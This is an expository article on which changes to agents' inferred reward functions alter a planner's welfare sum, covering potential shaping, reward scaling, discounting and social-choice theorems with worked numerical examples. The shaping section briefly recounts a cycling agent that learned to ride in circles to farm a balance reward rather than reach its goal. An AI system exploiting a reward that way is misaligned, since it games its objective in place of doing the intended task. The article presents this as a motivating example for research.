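# Which Changes to Agents' Rewards Alter a Welfare Sum

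## Rewards, returns and the sum a planner maximises

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with decisions over time, a reward function assigns a number to each action an agent can take in each situation, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as possible. In inverse reinforcement learning, a researcher observes what an agent does and infers a reward function that would explain it. When one decision affects several people, a planner can use both methods by inferring a reward function for each person, adding the functions up and choosing the course of action with the highest total.

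*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) sets out a procedure for designing a policy to allocate donor hearts. The procedure elicits from each stakeholder a vector of weights on the features of an outcome, scales every vector to length one, and averages them into an objective for the policy. This averaging "requires fixing a common normalization", which the stakeholders' answers do not provide. The same difficulty arises whenever a planner infers agents' reward functions from their behaviour and then adds them, because behaviour is always compatible with a whole family of reward functions. Some differences within that family change which option has the highest total, though others have no effect on it.

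### From reward to expected return

The standard model of a decision over time is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and dynamics that give the probability of moving to each state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Another distribution gives the probability of each starting state. The reward function $R(s,a,s')$ gives the number an agent receives for moving from $s$ to $s'$ by action $a$. A discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay.

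A trajectory is a full history $s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, s_2, \ldots$, and its return is the discounted total of the rewards along it:

$$G = \sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 delayed by two steps adds 8.1 to the return. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The policy and the dynamics together determine the probability of every trajectory, and the expected return, $J(\pi)$, is the average return under those probabilities. A best policy has the highest $J$.

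In some tasks, a terminal state ends the episode, and the agent receives no reward after it. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, model a terminal state as one that leads only to itself and always gives zero reward, so that a task with an end fits a formalism of endless trajectories. They also require $\gamma$ to lie strictly between 0 and 1, which keeps an endless sum finite. If a task is certain to stop after two steps, the sum is finite even when $\gamma = 1$.

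### Several agents and one total

Now let $n$ agents share the same states and dynamics, and give agent $i$ its own reward function $R_i$ and hence its own expected return $J_i$. The policy $\pi$ becomes a joint policy, which gives the probabilities of all the agents' actions at once. The welfare sum is

$$W(\pi) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} J_i(\pi).$$

If all agents discount at the same rate, the order of summation does not matter:

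$$\sum_i \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R_i(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \sum_i R_i(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big].$$

So $W$ is the expected return of one imaginary agent whose reward is $R_1 + \cdots + R_n$, and the planner can find the best joint policy with single-agent methods.

It matters that the agents share $\gamma$. Suppose one agent discounts at 0.9 and another at 0.5. Their immediate rewards count equally, but a reward ten steps away keeps about 35% of its value for the first agent and about 0.1% for the second, so the first agent's rewards count about 350 times as much at that distance. A single reward on transitions with a single discount factor cannot in general reproduce this changing ratio. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) addresses this problem, where "non-Markovian" means that the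 reward depends on the history and not just on the current transition. From here on, all agents share one $\gamma$.

The usual reason for adding, rather than looking only to the worst-off agent, say, is a theorem due to the economist John Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out the premises for a fixed population that faces lotteries over outcomes. Each individual's ranking of the lotteries obeys the axioms of expected utility theory, which means that some utility function $u_i$ reproduces the ranking through its expected value. The overall ranking, the one from the standpoint of everybody, obeys the same axioms. And if one lottery is at least as good as another for every individual, then it is at least as good overall, and strictly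 better overall if it is strictly better for someone. It follows that the overall ranking goes by the expected value of

$$u = \sum_i a_i u_i + b$$

with positive weights $a_i$. A policy is a lottery over trajectories, so if the return is an agent's utility, $J_i$ is its expected utility and the theorem applies to policies directly.

Harsanyi's theorem yields a weighted sum of utilities, not the plain sum. The axioms fix each $u_i$ only up to a positive multiple and an added constant, so doubling $u_i$ and halving $a_i$ leaves the overall ranking unchanged. One can therefore always choose units in which every weight equals one, but the theorem does not determine those units, and a planner who adds utilities in other units maximises a different total. Harsanyi acknowledged much of this in his notes, where he wrote that two people with identical preferences among risky prospects may still differ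 in the zero points and scales of their utilities. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, reports a related objection from the economist Amartya Sen, that the weights depend on which utility functions one starts with, whereas classical utilitarianism gives everyone the same weight. Mongin proved a version in which the same weights apply to every possible collection of individual utilities. This answers Sen's complaint about dependence, but equal weights still need a separate requirement of symmetry between persons. Greaves, who defends Harsanyi on other points, concedes that he established only weighted utilitarianism.

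Machine learning researchers have also adopted the additive form, often citing Harsanyi to justify it. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) cites him for taking the population's average utility as the target when people with different tastes compare a language model's outputs. (For a fixed number of people, the average and the sum rank everything alike.) One of its examples shows how much the total depends on strength of preference. Suppose 70% of users value an option at 1, the other 30% value it at −10, and everyone values the alternative at 0. The option's average is $0.7 - 3 = -2.3$, so the alternative should win. But users choose with some noise, and under the paper's choice model about 51% of all comparisons still favour the option. Fitting a single utility function to the pooled choices therefore gets the sign wrong. This is the appeal of the procedure at issue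 here, which infers each agent's reward separately and then adds them.

### Ann and Ben

A small example is enough to test most changes of reward. A planner must send two people, Ann and Ben, by one of two routes. The left route passes through state $x$ and the right route through state $y$. Each route ends after two steps. Ann and Ben receive rewards only on the second step, and there is no discounting ($\gamma = 1$).

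| | Left, through $x$ | Right, through $y$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ann's return | 4 | 1 |
| Ben's return | 0 | 2 |
| Welfare sum | 4 | 3 |

Ann would choose left and Ben would choose right. The planner goes left because the welfare sum is 4 on the left and 3 on the right. Randomising cannot raise the sum above 4, because if the planner goes left with probability $p$, the sum is $4p + 3(1-p) = 3 + p$, which is highest at $p = 1$.

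It is worth seeing which numbers carry the decision. The gap between the two totals is

$$W(\text{left}) - W(\text{right}) = (4 - 1) + (0 - 2) = 3 - 2 = 1.$$

Ann would lose 3 and Ben would gain 2 from a switch to the right. The planner compares that loss with that gain, so the levels Ann and Ben start from don't affect the choice.

This gives a simple test for any change to an agent's reward. Write $J_i'(\pi)$ for the agent's expected return after the change and $D_i(\pi) = J_i'(\pi) - J_i(\pi)$ for the return shift, the amount by which the change alters that agent's expected return under policy $\pi$. The new welfare sum is

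$$W'(\pi) = W(\pi) + \sum_i D_i(\pi).$$

If each $D_i$ is the same for every policy, the change adds a constant to $W$ and does not change the ranking of policies. If a shift varies with the policy, the ranking may change, though the best policy may stay the same if the variation is small enough. In the example, a change to one person's reward makes the planner choose right exactly when $D(\text{left}) - D(\text{right})$ is below −1, and the routes tie at −1.

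### Why behaviour does not settle a reward

So far the planner has been given the table. In practice the planner would have to reconstruct it, for instance by watching Ann and Ben each choose a route alone. If Ann goes left every time, the planner learns only that left gives her a higher reward.

Noisy choices are more informative. A common assumption is the Boltzmann choice model, in which an option is more likely to be chosen the higher its value, with a parameter $\beta$ for how consistent the chooser is. For Ann it gives

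$$P(\text{left}) = \frac{e^{4\beta}}{e^{4\beta} + e^{\beta}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-3\beta}}.$$

At $\beta = 1$, Ann goes left about 95% of the time and, by the same calculation, Ben goes right about 88% of the time. A planner who knows that $\beta = 1$ can calculate the two stakes, 3 and 2, from these frequencies. But Ann would also go left about 95% of the time if her returns were 14 and 11, or if she received her 4 on entering $x$ instead of on leaving it. The planner cannot distinguish these three cases by observing this choice, however many times it is made.

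*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) works through a result from econometrics for agents who choose in this noisy way. Even with unlimited data and known dynamics and discount factor, behaviour determines the reward only up to a term built from an arbitrary function of the state, called potential shaping. Economists who estimate such models usually remove this freedom by assumption. In a well-known study of when to replace bus engines, the model specifies the payoff of replacing the engine, and everything else is then determined from the data. Kang stresses that this normalisation does not restrict the preferences the model can represent, which is a good reason to adopt it when the aim is to predict one agent's choices. However, some of the numbers in the finished reward function then come from the analyst.

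How much about the reward remains undetermined depends on what the planner observes. Skalse and colleagues found that Boltzmann choices with a known $\beta$ determine the reward more closely than preferences between lotteries over trajectories, which never reveal its scale. Observing only which policies are best determines the reward even less closely.

### Two kinds of invariance

An invariance is a change to the reward function that leaves some object computed from it exactly as it was. The object might be the agent's best policy, its Boltzmann choice probabilities, or its ranking of lotteries. Skalse and colleagues use the idea twice over. Let $f$ stand for the data source, so that a learner who faces the true reward $R^*$ observes $f(R^*)$. With unlimited data the learner may end up with any $R'$ for which $f(R') = f(R^*)$. Let $g$ stand for the application, the thing one wants to compute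 from the reward. The learner's leftover uncertainty is harmless if

$$f(R') = f(R^*) \quad \text{implies} \quad g(R') = g(R^*).$$

For a single agent the news is mostly good. When the application is to find that agent's own best policy in the environment where the learning took place, Skalse and colleagues conclude that the ambiguity of most data sources causes no trouble. Whatever the data leave open, the best policy does not depend on it. (The exception they single out is noiseless comparisons between trajectories, which reveal order without strength.)

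A planner who maximises a sum has a different application $g$, which takes the whole list of rewards $R_1, \ldots, R_n$ and returns the joint policy with the highest welfare sum. The condition has to hold when every reward varies within the limits that its own data allow. Invariance of each agent's best policy does not guarantee this. Skalse and colleagues prove that an invariance of one object passes to anything one can compute from that object alone, but the best policy for the sum cannot be computed from a list of individual best policies.

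To see why, suppose Ann's returns change from 4 on the left and 1 on the right to 2 and 1, while Ben's stay the same. Ann ranks every policy as before, including those that toss a coin, because her expected return still rises with the probability of going left. But the totals are now 2 on the left and 3 on the right, so the planner goes right. Ann's stake has shrunk from 3 to 1, which can't be seen from her ranking of policies.

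A change to rewards that is harmless for one agent therefore needs a second check before the planner adds up the agents' returns. Three such changes are common: potential shaping, multiplying all of one agent's rewards by a positive number, and adding a constant to one agent's reward at every step. On two-step routes like these, each leaves Ann's own best route unchanged, so all three are easily grouped as "reward ambiguity". Skalse and colleagues have reason to list shaping and scaling together, since preferences over lotteries determine neither. *Policy Aggregation* (2024), on combining the policies of agents with different rewards, treats invariance to affine transformations as a crucial property, and an affine transformation combines a change of scale with an added constant. The planner, who has just sent Ann and Ben left by a margin of 1, must consider scaling, added constants and shaping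 separately to find out which can change that choice to right.

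## Potential shaping of each agent's reward

Potential shaping began as a way to make machines learn faster. An agent rewarded only at a distant goal gets no guidance on the way there, so designers add smaller rewards for apparent progress. But these added rewards can draw the agent away from the goal. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Mannion, Devlin and colleagues, 2017) describes how Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to cycle to a goal and gave it an extra reward for staying balanced. The agent learned to ride in circles because collecting that reward repeatedly earned it more than reaching the goal.

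Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of extra reward that avoids this. The designer picks any function $\Phi$ of the state (the potential), sets it to zero at terminal states, and adds

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. The potential works like height on a map. The agent gains points for climbing and loses them for descending, so without discounting a lap that ends where it began earns nothing.

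They prove that adding a reward of this form leaves the best policies unchanged, whatever the original reward and the dynamics. For an added reward of any other form, there are some dynamics and some original reward for which the addition leads to a worse policy. The course notes *Reward Shaping* credit Porteus (1975) with an earlier proof that additions of this form preserve the best policies. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that potential shaping is still the only addition guaranteed to preserve them even when the designer has certain kinds of knowledge about the dynamics.

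A designer chooses $\Phi$ and so knows it, but a planner who infers Ben's reward from his behaviour cannot tell what potential shaping it contains. The inferred reward may include a potential that nobody chose, and observing Ben further in the same setting would not reveal it. By the theorem, this potential does not change Ben's best policy. Whether it changes the planner's choice depends on the return shift derived in the proof.

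### Why the potentials cancel

Take a trajectory that stops after $T$ steps and add up the shaping rewards along it:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^t\Phi(s_t)-\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\Phi(s_t) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

Each potential between the two ends appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so only the ends survive. If $s_T$ is a terminal state, $\Phi(s_T)=0$. If the trajectory never ends, $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero as $T$ grows, provided that $\gamma<1$ and the potential is bounded. Either way the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$. A policy has no influence on where the trajectory starts, so the return shift is

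$$D(\pi) = -\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s_0)]$$

for every policy $\pi$.

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, reaches the same result by counting visits. Arriving at a state adds its potential, discounted by one step, to the reward, and leaving subtracts its full potential. These two amounts cancel for every visit except the one at the start, which has no arrival.

The theorem covers only which policies are best for the agent, but its proof also shows that potential shaping leaves every difference $J(\pi)-J(\pi')$ between two policies unchanged. The planner's choice depends on these differences.

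Suppose that Ben's inferred reward contains a potential with $\Phi(s_0)=3$, $\Phi(x)=-10$ and $\Phi(y)=10$. There is still no discounting, and Ann's rewards are unchanged.

| | Left, through $x$ | Right, through $y$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ben's first step | $0-10-3=-13$ | $0+10-3=7$ |
| Ben's second step | $0+0+10=10$ | $2+0-10=-8$ |
| Ben's return | −3 | −1 |
| Ann's return | 4 | 1 |
| Welfare sum | 1 | 0 |

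Ben's step reward is now positive for arriving at $y$ and negative for leaving it, whereas the original rewards were 0 and 2. His return has fallen by exactly 3 on both routes, so left is still better by 1.

The same holds when every agent has a potential of its own. Let agent $i$ have potential $\Phi_i$, and let the planner give that agent a fixed weight $w_i$ (all equal to one in the plain sum). Then

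$$\sum_i w_i\big[R_i+\gamma\Phi_i(s')-\Phi_i(s)\big] = \sum_i w_iR_i+\gamma\Psi(s')-\Psi(s), \qquad \Psi=\sum_i w_i\Phi_i.$$

The sum of the shaped rewards is therefore the summed reward shaped by the potential $\Psi$. Since $\Psi$ is zero at terminal states whenever each $\Phi_i$ is, shaping changes the total by $-\mathbb{E}[\Psi(s_0)]$ under every joint policy. The agents' potentials can differ, and the planner need not know any of them. The weights must be fixed in advance, however, because computing them from the shaped rewards, as some normalisation methods do, makes them depend on the potentials.

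Mannion and colleagues studied a single agent with several objectives. The mathematics is the same, with objectives in place of persons. They prove the result for each objective separately and remark that the proof extends easily to a combined reward. Their 2017 experiments are consistent with this. A simulated submarine had to trade the value of a treasure against the time needed to reach it, and a learning algorithm maximised a weighted sum of the two under 100 different weightings. The algorithm settled on the same two treasures with no potential, a helpful one or a misleading one. In a modified version of the task, where a weighted sum can pick out all ten treasures, it found all ten in each case. The potentials changed only how quickly it found them.

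### Other changes can reverse the choice

Ng and colleagues showed that no addition other than potential shaping is safe for every possible dynamics. The planner, however, has one environment with known dynamics, so other changes might be safe. The agents paired together can still vary, and a change to Ann's reward may be harmless when she is paired with Ben but harmful with someone else. Requiring a change to be safe whoever the other agents are gives a separate converse, with the dynamics held fixed.

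Suppose a change adds $\Delta(s,a,s')$ to agent 1's reward, and let $D(\pi)$ be the expected return of $\Delta$, that is, the return shift. Suppose also that $D$ is not the same for every policy. Now introduce a second agent with reward

$$R_2=-R_1-\tfrac12\Delta.$$

With agent 1's true reward, the two rewards add up to $-\frac12\Delta$, so the welfare sum is $-\frac12D(\pi)$. With the altered reward, they add up to $+\frac12\Delta$, so the welfare sum is $+\frac12D(\pi)$. This reverses the ranking of joint policies, so the planner now chooses a policy that maximizes $D$ and therefore minimizes the true welfare sum.

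Suppose the change raises Ann's return on the right from 1 to 1.5. She still prefers left, and with Ben the planner still goes left, since the returns sum to 4 on the left and 3.5 on the right. If Carl replaces Ben, with returns of −4 on the left and −1.25 on the right, the true sums are 0 on the left and −0.25 on the right, so the planner should go left. With Ann's altered reward, the sums are 0 and 0.25, so the planner goes right.

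Carl wants almost exactly the opposite of what Ann wants, but the planner's choice could flip without anyone like him. Ann's stake in going left has shrunk from 3 to 2.5, so the choice flips whenever the others together gain between 2.5 and 3 from going right, which could happen in a large group even if no one resembles Carl. A planner who already knows the others' rewards can ignore the change if the margin is larger than any possible variation in $D$. But the converse is about changes that must be safe whatever the others want, and such a change must shift the return by the same amount for every policy.

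Which changes meet this condition? Treat $\Delta$ as a reward function in its own right. If $D$ is constant, every policy earns the same from $\Delta$, so every policy is best for it. Let $V(s)$ be the highest expected return of $\Delta$ from state $s$ onwards. At any state the agent can reach, every action must achieve $V(s)$, because otherwise a policy that went there and took the worse action would earn less than the others. So for every action $a$,

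$$\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\big]=V(s).$$

Setting $\Phi=-V$ and rearranging gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta(s,a,s')]=\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')]-\Phi(s).$$

This is potential shaping, averaged over the possible next states, and $\Phi$ is zero at terminal states because $V$ is. The averaging also allows successor-state redistribution, which keeps the expected reward of each state and action the same. For example, if an action leads to two states with equal probability, one can add 1 to the reward for reaching one state and subtract 1 from the reward for reaching the other. Rewards on transitions that no policy can reach can also vary freely. Apart from these, potential shaping is the only change to an agent's reward that is safe whatever the other agents' rewards are.

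### What kinds of data leave open

The safe changes can be compared with the changes that cannot be detected from an agent's behaviour. Skalse and colleagues prove in Theorem 3.3 that the policy of an agent who follows the Boltzmann choice model with a known $\beta$ determines its reward up to potential shaping and successor-state redistribution. The same holds for maximum causal entropy, a model in which the agent maximises its reward plus a bonus for acting randomly. If the planner sees only sampled trajectories and not the policy itself, rewards on unreachable transitions are also undetermined.

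These are exactly the changes that passed the test above. So a planner with unlimited data of this kind can infer each agent's reward separately, add the results and choose the same joint policy as a planner who knew the true rewards. This conclusion depends on strong assumptions: the model of choice must be right, $\beta$ must be known for each agent, and the dynamics must be the same as when the agents were observed.

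Harsanyi's premises concern preferences between lotteries, which here are lotteries over trajectories. Skalse and colleagues show in Theorem 3.12 that these preferences determine the reward up to three changes: multiplication by a positive number, arbitrary rewards on unreachable transitions, and potential shaping in which $\Phi$ has the same value at every starting state. $\Phi$ must be equal across starting states because the lotteries can include trajectories that start in different states. A planner who cannot choose the starting state does not need this restriction. For example, if an episode starts in one of two states with equal probability, and their potentials are 4 and 0, shaping changes the expected return by −2 under every policy.

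The multiplication causes the problem, because multiplying agent $i$'s reward by an unknown factor $c$ shifts its return by $(c-1)J_i(\pi)$, which varies with the policy unless $c=1$ or the agent is indifferent between all policies. Lottery data therefore determine each agent's ranking of policies completely, but they don't give the planner each agent's factor.

### Endings, cut-offs and discount rates

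The cancellation depends on the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ vanishing at the end. In an example from Grześ where it does not, an agent moves from a state with potential 0 to one of two terminal states. The first gives no reward and has potential 1000, while the second gives a reward of 100 and has potential 10. After shaping, the first is worth $1000\gamma$ and the second $100+10\gamma$, so the agent wrongly prefers the first whenever $\gamma>10/99$, or about 0.1.

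Dropping the shaping reward from the last step, as Grześ suggested in earlier work, does not help. In the example with Ann and Ben, Ben would get $-13+0=-13$ on the left and $7+2=9$ on the right. The welfare sums would be −9 and 10, and the planner would go right. The last step has to cancel the potential that Ben built up on the way, which requires keeping the shaping reward and setting the terminal potential to zero. Without discounting, one common value at all terminal states would also work. With discounting, a common value $C$ leaves $\gamma^TC$, which depends on how long the episode lasts. (A potential that is constant everywhere just adds the same amount to the reward at each step.)

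If an agent's own episodes really end in those states, unequal potentials there would change its behaviour, so its behaviour can rule them out. Stopping a simulation early is the greater danger for a planner. Planning programs often stop simulating after a fixed number of steps, and Grześ points out that the state where a simulation stops counts as terminal for that trajectory, even if the task would continue. If the planner stopped after Ben's first step, his total would be −13 on the left and 7 on the right, so the right would lead by 20 before anyone had received any real reward.

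A designer knows $\Phi$ and can fix this by setting it to zero wherever a trajectory stops. Mannion and colleagues propose adding a final state with zero potential, moving every trajectory there at the end, and including the shaping reward for that last move. A planner who has only inferred the rewards cannot do either, because the potential is mixed into them. Simulating for longer helps if there is discounting. At $\gamma=0.99$, about 37% of the final potential remains after 100 steps and about 0.004% after 1,000.

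The planner can also keep the simulation short if it uses the same inferred reward to estimate what the agent would receive from the stopping state onwards, and adds that estimate to the total. Shaping lowers the value of continuing from $s_T$ by $\Phi(s_T)$, so the leftover term cancels. For Ben on the left, the first step gives −13 and continuing from $x$ gives 10, and adding them restores his return of −3.

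Discounting needs care of its own. Suppose that Ben does not discount, so that the potential hidden in his reward has the form $\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$, while the planner adds up everyone's step rewards and discounts the total at 0.9. Without shaping the sums are 3.6 on the left and 2.7 on the right. With it, Ben contributes $-13+0.9\times10=-4$ on the left and $7-0.9\times8=-0.2$ on the right. The sums become −0.4 and 0.7, and the choice flips. In general, if agent $i$'s potential was built with discount factor $\gamma_i$ and the planner uses $\gamma$, then

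$$\gamma_i\Phi_i(s')-\Phi_i(s)=\big[\gamma\Phi_i(s')-\Phi_i(s)\big]+(\gamma_i-\gamma)\Phi_i(s').$$

The bracket cancels along the trajectory as before. The last term does not cancel, and at every step it adds an amount that depends on the states the policy visits. A planner could avoid the problem by discounting each agent's return at that agent's own rate before adding the returns together. Each agent's return would again shift by a constant, but the planner would no longer have a single summed reward.

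The potential must also depend on the state and not on the action. *Calculus on MDPs* lists generalisations in which it depends on the time step, the action, or both. A potential that changes over time also cancels except for its initial value at $s_0$. A potential on state–action pairs leaves $-\Phi(s_0,a_0)$, which can vary with the policy because the policy chooses $a_0$. If Ben's potential were 3 for going left from the start and 0 for going right, his return would drop by 3 on the left only, and the planner would choose right, 3 to 1, unless it first added the potential back.

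### Equilibria and Pareto comparisons

Most work on shaping with several agents concerns agents who each pursue their own reward. The usual solution is then a Nash equilibrium, a joint policy in which no agent can raise its own return by changing only its own policy. *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) proves that potential shaping preserves the Nash equilibria, however many of the agents receive it. The proof uses the cancellation above, since shaping changes all of an agent's returns by the same amount when the other agents' policies are fixed. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2011) allows each agent a different potential and adds a converse, that for any added reward on pairs of states that is not potential shaping, some game may exist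 in which the equilibria change.

Mannion and colleagues prove a similar result about Pareto comparisons, in which one policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Shaping shifts every policy's value on a given objective by the same amount, so it doesn't change these comparisons. If we treat each agent's reward as an objective, potential shaping therefore leaves the set of Pareto-optimal joint policies unchanged.

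The best sum also survives, but not because these sets do. A Nash equilibrium depends only on how each agent compares the results of its own alternatives, so we can change what an agent receives from the others' actions without disturbing any equilibrium. Suppose two agents each choose A or B once. The first number in each cell is the first agent's reward.

| | Second agent chooses A | Second agent chooses B |
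| --- | --- | --- |
| First agent chooses A | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| First agent chooses B | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both agents choosing A is an equilibrium with a total reward of 4, and both choosing B is an equilibrium with a total of 2. Suppose the first agent now receives an extra 3 whenever the second agent chooses B. The first agent cannot influence this bonus, so its preference between A and B stays the same whatever the second agent chooses, and the equilibria stay the same too. But both choosing B now has a total of 5, so a planner who maximises the sum switches to it. This does not contradict Lu and colleagues' converse, which concerns an added reward that has to be safe in every game. In some other games, the joint policy with the highest sum is not an equilibrium, so a guarantee about equilibria does not apply to it.

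Pareto comparisons also ignore the sizes of gains and losses. For example, cutting Ann's return on the left route from 4 to 2 makes the right route the one with the higher sum, but both routes remain Pareto-optimal.

Potential shaping can also affect the outcome when agents learn for themselves and nobody computes a best joint policy. Devlin and Kudenko show that shaping an agent's reward has the same effect on its learning as starting its estimates of future reward at the potential $\Phi$. This changes what the agent tries first, and so what the other agents experience. In their 2011 experiment, two learners could take a safe reward of 9 or try for 10 by choosing matching actions, but they received −10 if they failed to match. Without shaping, they settled on the reward of 10 in 72% of runs. A potential that favoured matching raised this to 100%. One that favoured mismatching lowered it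 to about 0%, and the learners settled for the safe 9 instead.

The ranking of outcomes was the same in all three conditions, and only the learners' route through them differed. *A Theoretical and Empirical Analysis of Reward Transformations in Multi-Objective Stochastic Games* (Mannion, Duggan and Howley, 2017) reports a similar effect with 100 simulated agents who chose between sections of a beach. The agents were scored on the quality of the range of trade-offs they found. One potential raised the average score from 2.16 to 2.85, and another lowered it to 1.97. A planner can therefore ignore hidden potentials when maximising the welfare sum directly, but not when handing the inferred rewards to separate learners and waiting for them to settle.

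## Multiplying one agent's reward by a constant

Preferences between lotteries don't determine the scale of each agent's reward, so a planner who infers Ben's reward from them may get any positive multiple of it. If the planner's version is $k$ times the original, Ben's return on each route is also $k$ times as large, while Ann's returns stay the same.

| | Left, through $x$ | Right, through $y$ |
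| --- | --- | --- |
| Ann's return | 4 | 1 |
| Ben's return | 0 | $2k$ |
| Welfare sum | 4 | $1+2k$ |

The planner goes right when $1+2k>4$, or $k>1.5$. At $k=2$, the right route totals 5 and the other route totals 4. Raising Ben's reward on the right from 2 to anything above 3 is therefore enough to change the choice, although the hidden potential in the previous section moved one of his step rewards by 13 points without affecting it.

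Ben ranks the routes, and any coin tosses between them, the same way for every $k$. If he chooses noisily, he goes right with probability $1/(1+e^{-2k\beta})$. Doubling his reward while halving $\beta$ leaves this probability unchanged, so only a planner who already knows $\beta$ can tell the two cases apart.

Multiplying Ann's reward by a constant has the opposite effect. If we multiply hers by $c$ and Ben's by $k$, the sums are $4c$ for left and $c+2k$ for right. The winner therefore depends only on the ratio $k/c$, and right wins when $k/c>1.5$.

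### A scale factor works as a weight

The planner with the wrong scale maximises $J_{\text{Ann}}+kJ_{\text{Ben}}$. A planner who knew both rewards exactly but chose to give Ben's $k$ times the weight would maximise the same sum, so an error of scale unintentionally makes one agent's interests count for more than the other's.

We can see this geometrically by plotting each policy as a point, with Ann's return on the horizontal axis and Ben's on the vertical. Left is the point (4, 0), right is (1, 2), and policies that randomize between them fill the segment that joins them. Policies with the same total lie on a straight line, along which Ann loses $k$ for every 1 that Ben gains, so changing $k$ changes the line's slope. The planner picks a policy where the segment meets the outermost of these lines that still touches it.

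Suppose there is also a middle route, which gives Ann 3 and Ben 0.8. The totals are now 4 on the left, $3+0.8k$ in the middle and $1+2k$ on the right. The left route has the highest total for $k$ below 1.25, the middle route from there to about 1.67, and the right route above that. All three routes are Pareto-optimal. Any policy that maximizes a weighted total with positive weights must be, because a policy that was at least as good for both people and better for one would have a higher total. So changing a positive scale factor can change which policy the planner chooses, but the choice always stays on the Pareto frontier, the set of Pareto-optimal policies.

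The converse also holds when the planner can randomise and there are finitely many states and actions. The achievable points then form a convex shape with flat sides, and every Pareto-optimal point has the highest weighted total for some choice of positive weights. A planner who knows each agent's reward up to a scale factor, but knows nothing about those factors, can therefore rule out policies that are not Pareto-optimal but has no grounds for choosing among the rest.

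Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, give a similar picture for an algorithm that makes many decisions affecting many people. They describe each option by a list of features and each person by a vector of weights on those features. A single vector, the algorithm's impact, summarises what its decisions deliver compared with choosing at random, and a person's welfare is the inner product of their preference vector with the impact. The achievable impacts form a convex set, and the welfare sum is highest at the boundary point farthest in the direction of the average preference vector. Multiplying one person's reward by $k > 1$ lengthens that person's preference vector without changing its direction, so their own ideal impact stays the same, but the average preference vector turns towards theirs.

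### Which factors are harmless

Scale always matters in the sense that, for every factor $k$ other than 1, there is some second agent whose presence makes the planner's choice reverse. For example, $k=1.1$ raises Ben's gain from going right from 2 to 2.2. If the second agent would lose 2.1 from going right, the planner should go left but goes right.

For any other positive $k$, the construction from the previous section gives such an agent, with reward $R_2=-\frac{1+k}{2}R_1$. The two rewards sum to $\frac{1-k}{2}R_1$ with the true $R_1$ and to $-\frac{1-k}{2}R_1$ with $kR_1$, so the planner's ranking reverses unless agent 1 is indifferent between all policies.

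It does not follow that every factor changes every choice. With Ann as the other person, the planner keeps going left for any $k$ up to 1.5, however close to zero. And two kinds of case are safe whatever the size of the factors:

- If every agent's reward is multiplied by the same $c$, the welfare sum becomes $cW(\pi)$, which ranks policies as before.
- If one policy is best for every agent, it has the highest weighted total for all positive weights. Scale matters only where people disagree.

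In a large group, one person's factor rarely decides anything, but factors can still do damage together. Let $\delta_i$ be agent $i$'s gain from going left rather than right, and $c_i$ the factor on that agent's reward. Writing a bar for the average over the $n$ agents,

$$\sum_i c_i\delta_i = n\big[\bar c\,\bar\delta+\operatorname{Cov}(c,\delta)\big].$$

The covariance is the average of $(c_i-\bar c)(\delta_i-\bar\delta)$. If people's factors are unrelated to which way they lean, the covariance should be close to zero in a large group, and the total keeps its sign unless the true margin is small. The total can change sign when people on one side tend to have larger factors. For Ann and Ben at $k=2$, the average factor is 1.5, the average gain from going left is 0.5 and the covariance is −1.25. The total is $2(0.75-1.25)=-1$, which is the one-point lead for the right route.

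### A sum needs comparable units but not comparable zeros

Economists have a precise way of putting this. In *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), Amartya Sen classified rules for social choice by the changes to individual utilities that leave their verdicts alone. Replace each person's utility $u_i$ by $a_iu_i+b_i$, with $a_i$ positive. If all the $a_i$ equal a common $a$, then

$$\sum_i(au_i+b_i)=a\sum_iu_i+\sum_ib_i,$$

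and the ranking of options stays the same even though every person has a different $b_i$. If the $a_i$ differ, the ranking can change. Utilitarians therefore have to know how one person's unit of utility compares with another's, but they don't have to know whether the two people's zeros mark the same level of well-being. (Here each $b_i$ is added once to a person's total, the same total for every option. A constant added to the reward at every step is a different matter if episodes vary in length.)

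Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers proved a converse in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* (1977). Suppose a rule can rank the options for any collection of utilities, and compares two options using only people's utilities in those two. Suppose it also treats people alike, and ranks one option above another if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. If its rankings stay the same when everyone's utilities are multiplied by a common positive factor and a separate constant is added to each person's, then it must rank options by the sum of utilities. This last condition is appropriate when people's units of utility are comparable but their zeros are not.

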